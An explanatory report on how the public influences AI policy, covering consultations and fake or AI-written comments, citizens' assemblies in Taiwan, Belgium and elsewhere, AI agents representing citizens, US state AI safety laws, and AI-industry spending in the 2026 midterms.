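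If businesses have more influence than other commenters in AI consultations, better evidence does not seem to be the reason. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. They did not test whether agencies followed the better-documented advice. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress.

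An agency that has to answer arguments needs to answer each one only once, however many people make it. Mass campaigns, in which many people send the same letter, therefore achieve little in rulemaking. Steven Balla and colleagues studied these campaigns at the EPA in *Lost in the Flood?* and found that the agency was less likely to change a rule in response to them than in response to detailed technical comments. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns from their data for this reason. They also excluded 10,452 submissions for being too short, 8,327 of them from individuals.

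The legal scholar Nina Mendelson argues that agencies should take ordinary people's comments seriously as expressions of what the public wants. Her view is most persuasive when a rule depends on value judgments, such as how much privacy to give up for safety. But the number of comments is a poor measure of public opinion, because anyone with enough money or software can inflate it.

### Fake comments and AI-written ones

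In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received around 25 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million of these in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student submitted 7.7 million opposing it under invented names.

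None of this required advanced AI, which mainly makes fakes harder to recognise. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a language model to write 1,001 comments on a change to Idaho's health programme for the poor. They made up more than half of all comments received, and people who tried to tell them from genuine ones did about as well as if they had guessed. Weiss then told the government and withdrew the comments.

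Fake responses do the most harm when officials or journalists count how many people took each side. Ten thousand fake letters could have changed the 88% figure in Britain, but they would add nothing to a legal argument that one real person had already made.

Honest use of AI may distort consultations too. Spangher and colleagues asked several language models to comment on 558 proposed rules and compared their comments with what people had written. Only 18% to 30% of the models' points matched a point that some human had made. One model, GPT-5 mini, mostly suggested amendments and opposed a proposal in only 5% of its points, compared with 30% for people. Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, so current ones may do better. A person who tells a chatbot about their own experience will also get a less generic letter. But if many people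 asked for help with only a vague idea of what they wanted, agencies would receive more suggested amendments and less opposition.

Agencies also use AI to read comments. In 2025, Canada's government received 64,600 answers from 11,383 respondents for its AI strategy and processed them with language models under human supervision. According to BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, 83% of respondents were individuals. *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) measured how closely each person's answers resembled any sentence in the official summaries on education and trust.

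Mahajan found that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust. These totals mean little, because Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16% of any normally distributed group would score that low, even with an excellent summary.

More importantly, the summaries missed critics much more often than supporters. The education summary missed 79% of those who criticised the way schools were adopting technology, but none of those who wrote about skills for the digital economy. The trust summary missed 88% of the people who distrusted both the technology and its oversight. Both summaries also represented participants less well than six randomly chosen responses did. That comparison is slightly unfair because participants' answers naturally sound more like each other than like an official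 summary, but style alone would not explain the gap between critics and supporters.

### The legibility trap

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue that governments filtered out objections to a system's existence long before they used AI to read comments. They call this problem the legibility trap. An agency must document that it consulted people, so it decides in advance what to record, such as the number of meetings or suggestions for improvement. If someone says the system should not exist, their objection does not fit those categories, and officials record that the person took part without addressing what they said.

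Pandey and Saxena studied 22 documents about three American cases. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials use software to score the risk of child abuse when someone reports a family. The county said it had sought community input at six meetings, but the participants it named were mainly staff, service providers, advocacy groups and foundations. The documents do not mention affected families taking part, or record the objection that the software treats poverty as a danger to children.

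Detroit residents testified for years against police use of facial recognition, but the city council extended the contract in 2020. The next year, the council passed an ordinance requiring a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The residents had changed the law, though the police can bypass it in "exigent circumstances" that they define themselves.

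Oakland, California, went further after residents organised against a surveillance centre at its port. Pandey and Saxena identify four features that gave the public more power there:

- The law allowed the city to refuse a technology before any particular consultation began.
- A privacy commission independent of the police reviews each proposal.
- The city must find that the benefits outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe.
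- The police must report every year on the technology they use.

The commission's advice does not bind the city council, but the council must consider it before approving a purchase. Officials in Allegheny County could report having held a consultation, but it was not a condition of their decision.

Three cases are too few to establish that every government makes this mistake, and the documents are better evidence of what officials wrote than of what they thought. Britain's copyright consultation is a partial exception, because ministers recorded overwhelming opposition and then backed down. But their survey included an option for expressing that opposition. It had no option for stopping AI companies from training new models at all, so anyone who wanted that would have had to write it in.

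Even Oakland's law depends on officials cooperating. The commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and campaigners sued the city, alleging that the police and the city attorney had failed to give the commission documents it had requested.

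## Citizens' assemblies on AI convened for governments

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to mirror the population, who study a question and make recommendations to a public body. Smaller ones are often called citizens' panels. Written consultations attract people who already care about the subject, while a lottery also reaches people who would never have sent a comment. Assemblies are nearly always advisory.

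### How an assembly works

Organisers usually choose members by lottery in two stages. They first send invitations to thousands of random addresses or phone numbers. They then draw members from the people who accept, so that the group matches the population by characteristics such as age, gender and region. If 30% of adults are over 60, about 30% of the places go to people over 60.

The second draw can correct only for characteristics that the organisers consider. For a 2024 assembly on AI, Taiwan's government sent 200,000 text messages and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of under 1%. It balanced the final group by age, gender and place of residence but not by education. About 88% of the participants had a college or graduate degree, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*.

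The members then hear evidence, discuss it in small groups, vote and report to the government. The organiser can steer the result at every step.

| Step | What happens | How an organiser could steer it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A public body sets the task | Ask how to use a technology but not whether to use it |
| Lottery | Organisers invite people, then balance the group | Ignore a characteristic that affects opinions |
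| Evidence | Experts brief the members and answer questions | Invite mostly speakers who favour the technology |
| Discussion | Facilitators lead groups of about ten | Hurry past disagreements |
| Vote and report | Members approve proposals or a joint text | Merge or soften proposals while drafting |
| Response | The government says what it will do | Welcome the report without committing to anything |

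The question put to the assembly probably matters most, because it affects which experts the organisers invite and which proposals seem relevant. Members who spend three weekends on how hospitals can use AI safely are unlikely to conclude that hospitals should hire more nurses instead. Organisers can reduce the risk of bias by letting members call their own witnesses and having an independent committee control the briefing material.

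### Taiwan's assembly and the anti-fraud law

Taiwan's assembly is the best-known case in which ordinary people appear to have written an AI law. Scammers had been using the names and faces of famous people, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to advertise fake investments on social media. On 23 March 2024 the digital ministry brought 447 people together online for an afternoon, with help from a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which had also run Meta's forums. They met in 44 groups, with software that divided the speaking time and prompted quiet people to talk.

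The participants discussed how large platforms should use AI against false information and whether companies or the government should take charge. They answered the same survey before and after the discussion. Most proposals already had overwhelming support, and discussion slightly reduced it. Support for heavy fines on platforms that misuse AI fell by 4.4 percentage points to 85.5%. Support for requiring platforms to disclose their algorithms fell the most, from about 83% to 56%. Some answers gave legislators little guidance, since 85% of participants wanted platforms to bear the main responsibility and 86% wanted the government to.

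Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, describes a more decisive result. In an interview published by archive.tw (2025), Tang says that language models analysed the groups' conversations as they took place and combined the groups' ideas into a package. Tang's website, audreyt.pages.dev, lists three measures: label unsigned advertisements as probable scams, make platforms liable for victims' losses, and slow down the services of companies that refuse to comply. Tang says that more than 85% of participants were happy with the package, that the rest could live with it, and that it therefore became law.

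The law that followed resembles this package. According to *Online Advertising Platforms' Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*, a guide by the law firm Winkler Partners, platforms must verify who places and pays for advertisements, ensure that deepfakes carry a label, and remove suspected scams within 24 hours of a notice. A platform that fails to act on a notice may have to compensate victims jointly with the advertiser. For serious violations, the government can restrict the platform's network traffic. In May 2025, the government fined Meta about $34,000 over two Facebook advertisements that did not disclose who was behind them.

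But the government was working on the law before the assembly met:

- **July 2022:** The government adopts a national strategy against fraud, according to the Ministry of Justice.
- **October 2023:** The interior ministry announces fines for platforms that leave up fraudulent investment advertisements for more than 24 hours after a police notice (Taipei Times (2023) reports a fine of NT$120,000 each, or about $4,000).
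- **22 March 2024:** The Taipei Times (2024) reports that the interior ministry is drafting a special anti-fraud law and will send it to the legislature by the end of April.
- **23 March 2024:** The assembly meets.
- **9 May 2024:** The cabinet approves the draft.
- **12 July 2024:** The legislature passes it, as Taiwan Today's *EY welcomes LY's passage of fraud-fighting regulations* (2024) reports.

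Taiwan would therefore almost certainly have passed an anti-fraud law without the assembly, but the participants may have influenced its contents. The digital ministry says only that the assembly's opinions "correspond to" the cabinet's draft, which would be true even if nobody had changed the draft because of them. The survey results it published include no question about compensating victims or slowing down traffic, although participants may have raised both in discussion. Comparing the final law with the interior ministry's draft from before 23 March would show whether those measures were new.

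The assembly may also have made the law easier to pass. No party had a majority, and legislators from rival parties could cite public support that was not tied to any party.

Tang says that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025. According to figures that platforms gave the Ministry of Digital Affairs in September 2026, Meta had removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan since March 2024. That figure doesn't show how many scam advertisements users still saw, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Tang's claim. If the law did reduce fraud, the assembly deserves credit only for the parts it changed.

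### Belgium's panel on AI

Belgium convened its panel too late to influence the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, because negotiators had already agreed on it. When Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, its foreign ministry sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people, according to Agence Europe's *Belgian Presidency of EU inaugurates a citizens' panel on artificial intelligence* (2024). They met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April.

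The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) presents the panel's conclusions as nine "key messages", such as that AI should help workers without replacing them. Nobody can check whether a government has adopted a message that general. *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that ran the panel, describes the result as a vision, not a list of recommendations. The members did make a few specific suggestions, including a tax on robots to pay for retraining and a licence system for using artists' work.

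The political scientists Perle Petit and Alvaro Oleart, who observed the panel, are harsher. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026), they argue that the panel made existing policy look democratic while leaving no real opening to challenge it. The organisers presented AI through demonstrations that resembled a trade show, and the outcome largely matched the EU's plans to invest in the technology. Petit and Oleart also object that such panels replace organised groups, like trade unions, with individuals who have no way to keep up the pressure after they go home.

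The panel's report only partly supports this criticism. It calls for European investment in AI, but it also warns that a few companies have too much power over the technology and could endanger democracy, a warning those companies are unlikely to have welcomed. The Press Club in Brussels noted that members' concerns about deepfakes and AI's environmental impact went beyond the AI Act. Petit and Oleart's point about influence is better supported, because the members asked decision-makers to follow up on their work but the government had not promised to change anything.

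The panel got little publicity either. Its members wrote that the Belgian media's limited interest surprised them. A government can easily ignore an advisory panel that few people have heard of, because few voters will complain.

One objection to giving such panels more power comes from the philosopher Cristina Lafont, cited by Petit and Oleart. She argues that everyone outside the panel would have to defer blindly to a few people they never chose. "Empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many," she writes. A defender can reply that citizens already defer to legislators, and that a lottery picks fewer lawyers and rich people than an election does. But voters can remove a legislator, while an assembly has usually disbanded before anyone feels the effects of its advice.

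### Britain, Switzerland and the United Nations

Britain's People's Panel on AI had an even weaker connection to the government, which had not commissioned it and had no duty to respond to it. In November 2023, when ministers and AI companies met at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit, the non-profit Connected by Data brought 11 randomly selected people to London to follow public events around the summit. They made seven recommendations, including a global body for AI in which citizens would take part. The panel showed that people with no technical background could form useful opinions on AI within a week, but there is no clear sign that it changed any decision.

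In 2025 the Swiss university EPFL held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. Its members met for four full days and wrote proposals for political authorities, according to the organiser, the EPFL AI Center (2025). As in London, the organiser could guarantee a careful discussion but not a response from the government.

Connected by Data is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make assemblies a regular part of international AI governance. Its main target is the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments, companies and other groups discuss AI. The campaign launched a white paper around the Geneva meetings in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, published recommendations for the next dialogue. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. If the campaign succeeded, citizens would be advising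 a forum that cannot make binding rules, though they might get more publicity than the Belgian panel did.

Missions Publiques is among the campaign's supporters. Petit and Oleart point out that firms paid to run assemblies also lobby for more of them. These firms know better than most how to run an assembly well, but they have a financial reason to overstate what past assemblies achieved.

The AI assemblies in Taiwan and Belgium mostly discussed how people should use and regulate AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes that a global assembly help decide how fast companies develop AI. The essay's argument relies on a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter leaves only if they doubt that the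 others will stay.

In the essay's stag hunt, the stag is a pace slow enough to make AI safe, and the hare is a temporary lead over rivals. Companies and countries would slow down if they could be sure others were doing the same. Independent evaluators could check this, but a rival government may not trust evaluators hired by an American company. The proposed assembly would represent humanity and be independent of companies and governments, so all sides might trust it.

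The argument depends on every competitor preferring a shared, safe slowdown to winning the race. If one company or government would rather win, assurance that the others will slow down will not hold it back. The assembly would also need access to information that companies and armies keep secret, and it would have no power to punish anyone who cheated.

### Which recommendations governments adopt

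Assemblies on AI are too few and too recent to give a reliable rate of uptake. Research on local government offers a larger sample. *Cherry-picking participation* (Font, Smith and colleagues, 2018) followed 571 proposals from 39 public processes in three Spanish regions between 2007 and 2011. The processes included participatory budgets, in which residents help decide how to spend public money, as well as planning exercises and advisory councils. The researchers used official documents and 162 interviews to find out what had happened to each proposal three to seven years later.

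Local governments fully implemented 36% of the proposals, partly implemented or modified another 32%, and rejected or abandoned the remaining 32%. The researchers estimated how each characteristic affected a proposal's chance of full implementation, holding the others constant.

| Characteristic of the proposal | Chance if yes | Chance if no |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support from both the governing politicians and the responsible officials | 46% | 17% |
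| Money available from outside the local government | 49% | 31% |
| Low cost (compared with high cost) | 49% | 24% |
| Compatible with existing policy | 42% | 26% |
| Produced by a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Officials evidently picked cheap proposals that they already liked. The effect of official support may be somewhat exaggerated, because the interviews took place years later and people may remember having supported whatever succeeded. But proposals from well-run processes, with facilitators, outside consultants and good information, had a 45% chance of full implementation, compared with 24% for those from processes with none of these.

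A proposal to slow AI development would be expensive, contrary to most governments' policy and unpopular with the officials in charge of economic growth. All three characteristics made rejection more likely in the Spanish cases, even for local proposals such as one about a park, but the percentages from those cases do not transfer to a decision this large.

International figures look better. In 2020 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, reported on nearly 300 assemblies and similar processes, but it had implementation data for only 55. In 76% of those 55, the authorities had implemented more than half of the recommendations, and in 11% they had implemented none. The missing cases probably went worse, because a government that ignored an assembly has little reason to record what happened to the recommendations.

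### Why uptake overstates influence

Even a complete count of adopted recommendations would exaggerate an assembly's influence, because the government would have carried out some of them anyway. In the Spanish data, 59% of proposals did not challenge existing policy or practice.

Suppose an education ministry convenes an assembly on AI in schools. The members make 40 recommendations and the ministry adopts 24, so it announces an uptake of 60%. An internal plan from the previous year already contained 15 of the 24. Those 15 should come out of both the recommendations that the ministry adopted and the total:

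Uptake of new ideas = (24 − 15) ÷ (40 − 15) = 9 ÷ 25 = 36%

The assembly may not have caused all of the remaining nine. If a teachers' union was threatening to strike over four of them, we can clearly credit the assembly with only five. But the ministry might have dropped some of its 15 plans if the assembly had opposed them, so subtracting all 15 could slightly understate the assembly's influence.

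Counting also gives every recommendation the same weight. If a government accepts an assembly's 20 requests for new leaflets on AI safety but rejects its one request for a ban, the uptake is 95%.

### France's climate convention

In 2019, after the Yellow Vest protests against a fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron promised a convention of 150 randomly selected French citizens to find ways to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He made an unusually strong commitment to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations.

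The members delivered 149 proposals in June 2020. Within days, Macron accepted 146 of them and rejected three: a tax on dividends, a lower speed limit on motorways and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Uptake measured that week would have been 98%, but ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many of the 146. In February 2021, the members rated the government's handling of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

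The convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The climate law of 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours instead, which spared many more routes. The government had already imposed that limit on Air France in spring 2020 as a condition of its pandemic bailout. The law extended it to other airlines, so the convention may have influenced which airlines the limit covered.

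Macron's promise still meant that Parliament had to debate subjects it might otherwise have avoided, and that journalists could compare the law with the members' text line by line. But the members had no legal means of holding him to it, and industry groups could keep lobbying until the final vote, months after the convention had finished its main work.

### Ireland's assembly on abortion

Ireland's constitution had given a fetus and a pregnant woman an equal right to life since 1983, and only a referendum could change that. In 2016 the government asked an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider the subject. After five weekends of evidence and discussion, 64% of the members voted to make abortion available for any reason, though most of them wanted a limit on how late in pregnancy it could be done. This went further than many politicians had expected.

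A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and proposed legalizing abortion on request up to 12 weeks. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban, and parliament then passed a law with the 12-week limit.

The assembly was not the only cause. Campaigners had been demanding change for decades, and their support grew after Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 after a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In an exit poll, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote, so the assembly probably changed few voters' minds. It more likely influenced what the government asked them, by giving cautious politicians evidence that a randomly selected group of citizens would accept a more liberal law.

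A referendum also answers Lafont's objection, because the whole electorate decides and the assembly only helps write the question. The Irish government had to hold one to change the constitution, whereas Macron could choose how to treat most of the French assembly's proposals. None of the AI assemblies in Taiwan, Belgium, Britain or Switzerland led to a referendum.

### AI agents that speak for absent citizens

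Assemblies are slow and exclude nearly everyone. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested whether AI agents could take part on people's behalf. Each agent interviewed a person, then argued for that person's views against other agents. A separate AI model drafted a policy and revised it during the discussion.

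The researchers recruited 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. On privacy, for example, the choices included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance. Each participant tried three procedures in random order.

| Procedure | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The person debates with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI agent debates on the person's behalf | 6.9 |
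| One AI model interviews the person and writes the policy alone | 6.1 |

The paper reports that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the worst and best procedures, a figure that matches the most favourable of three measures. The reported effects imply 58% on the direct comparison between procedures and 40% on ratings given during the discussions. People judged the agents' procedure almost as fair as speaking for themselves.

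No group of humans deliberated together in any of the procedures, so the study cannot show that agents match a citizens' assembly. The researchers asked people to imagine choosing between using an agent and talking with other humans, and opinion split evenly. Much of the reason for holding an assembly is that people can change their minds after hearing others, but people changed their own budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them (13.9 percentage points on average) than when they took part directly (15.4).

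To find out which agents got their way, the team ran 5,947 more discussions in which AI models played the citizens as well. It measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the simulated citizen wanted:

Match = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a citizen wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 20 and the match is 90.

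Agents had more influence when they spoke later or were told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on the other four models tested, and agents based on Mistral Large had less. Two citizens with an equal chance in the lottery could therefore have unequal influence because one wrote better instructions. Loud people dominate human discussions too, but a facilitator can notice this. In the study with real people, 80% were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

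Most participants thought their own agent had represented them accurately, although one felt theirs had been "steamrolled". Anthis and colleagues do not settle who should be responsible when an agent misrepresents someone. That person may never find out that their agent conceded too much, whereas someone who attends an assembly can object on the spot, and a client can complain about a bad lawyer to a professional body.

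The public body that runs the process is the best candidate for this responsibility, because it chooses the model, writes the basic instructions and can delay the result. It could show people a transcript and let them correct or overrule their agent before the policy becomes final. The choice of model also matters, because the agents that represented real people in the experiment ran on Google's Gemini. A government that used them to write rules for AI companies would be relying on one of those companies to represent its citizens.

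## Elections, legislation and campaign money

Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, voters can remove politicians who ignore them. But they choose between candidates who will decide on hundreds of subjects, so a voter's view of AI must pass through several stages before it becomes law.

| Stage | What has to happen | A recent AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Enough people care about the issue to change their vote | AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in an American survey |
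| Candidates | Rivals take different positions | The two leading candidates in a New York primary had sponsored the same AI safety bill |
| Committee | Senior legislators let a bill proceed | The FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill, was still waiting in late 2026 |
| Vote | A majority agrees, or usually 60 of 100 in the US Senate | Senators voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws |
| Signature | A governor or president approves | California's governor vetoed SB 1047 |
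| Enforcement | Officials apply the law | The European Union postponed part of its AI Act |

Support for AI regulation is high but rarely decides how people vote. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026).

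Suppose 200,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 140,000 of them support a law requiring AI safety tests while 40,000 oppose it. Only 2% on each side would switch candidates over it. A candidate who backs the law gains 2,800 voters from the other candidate and loses 800. The net gain of 2,000 voters changes the margin by 4,000 votes, or two percentage points. That could decide a close race, but most members of Congress win by much more, so they can oppose a law that 70% of their voters want and keep their seats.

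### California's veto and its weaker law

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors.

Polls on SB 1047 differed widely. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 70% of Californians for the bill and 13% against in August 2024. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% for and 46% against after telling respondents that it would create a new state regulator and could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so their answers depended heavily on how the pollsters described it.

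OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. Legislators dropped the proposed regulator and limited the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then gave the amended bill tentative support. Although 70% of Californians supported the bill, nobody has traced a comparable change in its text to public opinion.

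The legislature passed SB 1047 by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom argued that it singled out large models, even when people used them for harmless purposes, and ignored smaller ones that could be dangerous. That day he also announced that outside experts would help the state develop better rules, which suggests he thought a flat refusal would be unpopular.

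The experts recommended more transparency, and Wiener wrote their ideas into a new bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who report dangers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own safety bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The AI Policy Institute put support among New Yorkers at 84%. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or weaken the bill, and she negotiated changes with its sponsors before signing it in December. The table compares the main provisions of these bills.

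| | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
| SB 53, signed | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million |
| RAISE Act as the legislature passed it | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
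| RAISE Act after Hochul's changes | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under SB 1047, a company that spent $1 billion on computing power to train a model could have been fined $100 million. SB 53 limits fines to $1 million per violation, or 0.1% of that spending. Both states also gave up the power to forbid a release in advance, so voters who wanted the state to stop a dangerous model did not get what they wanted. Voters who wanted AI companies to be more open got much of what they wanted.

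The sponsors' bargaining preserved the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline, although Hochul modelled most of her version on California's law. Public support may have strengthened the sponsors' position, but voters had no part in the final negotiations.

### The attempt to override the states

Companies that fail to stop a state law can ask Congress to override it, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the provision. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and children's safety groups opposed it. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, found that voters opposed the idea by about three to one.

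On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state enforcement of AI laws. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had collapsed hours earlier and even Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's main champion, voted to remove it once it was certain to fail. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that by November Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach it to. After Congress left it out of that year's defence bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

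Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise in June 2026. Their 269-page draft combined federal rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call (2026). Over the next seven weeks, they collected comments from companies, researchers and campaigners and turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, accept independent audits and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.

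The comments appear to have changed the text. The sponsors said in an announcement, republished by Capitol Releases, that they had narrowed the override and strengthened the auditing rules. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new one. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override some state protections and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

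Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December 2026, so California's and New York's laws remained in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects differences between state laws to outlast the midterm elections, although the new Congress could still set a federal standard.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their executives also tried to influence who was elected to that Congress, mainly through super PACs. These committees can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate.

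Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025 with $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that it also aims to punish legislators who push for state rules.

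A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's parent organisation, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not allow its donations to be spent on elections, though such a gift can free a group's other money for campaigning. The parent organisation does not have to name its other donors, as Citation Needed notes.

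AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table shows some of their main targets. Most of its figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent about $15 million for him | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
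| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent up to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million for Mike Rogers, a Republican | Rogers lost |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 for Rhett Marques, a Republican, in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
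| Colorado's 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, in the primary; the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance later spent $612,000 against her | Buckhout won the primary and lost the general election |

The New York race was the most expensive by far. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, and Leading the Future made him its main target. Its advertisements attacked him for his past work at Palantir, which supplies software for immigration enforcement, rather than for his views on AI. Democratic primary voters were more likely to care about immigration than about AI.

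Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores, and he lost to Lasher. But Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centres, and on election night he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from them. The attack did not clearly cause Bores's defeat either. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future's campaign made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026).

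Such spending may also affect politicians it doesn't target. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the committees were partly sending a signal to others. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and nobody would hear about it. Some politicians ignored the warning, including Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the industry's money in his campaign for the state senate and won.

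Committees can also report high win rates by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, claimed victory in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive races. Public First's candidates won ten of their first 11 races, according to an article on Representative Lieu's office website. The exception was Bores, in the race on which Public First spent the most.

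### What voters decided in November

Democrats won the House and the Senate. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews beat Graham after nicknaming her "Data Center Darline" and tying her to rising living costs. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had pro-AI records.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. By Newsweek's own ratings, the average Republican in Congress leans in favour of data centres, so an election that removed Republicans for any reason would have removed many supporters of AI. A better test would compare the losers with Republicans who held on to similarly close seats. Republicans backed by Public First lost too, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy.

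The public's dislike of AI changed how the industry spent its money. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the general election, mostly into safe seats, and finished with more than $20 million unspent. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. However, the companies had not changed their position on regulation.

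Voters had a more direct say in local ballot measures. They rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures that November, according to Stan. A measure puts one question to voters, so they don't have to weigh AI against abortion or taxes, and the result can bind the local government. But these votes were about buildings near voters' homes and gave them no say over what the companies would train in data centres elsewhere.

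The new Congress will meet on 3 January 2027, and Democrats will be able to subpoena companies and officials. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations Democrats have promised, including one into the chipmaker Nvidia. Investigations can uncover information that AI companies keep secret, and they don't require the president's signature.

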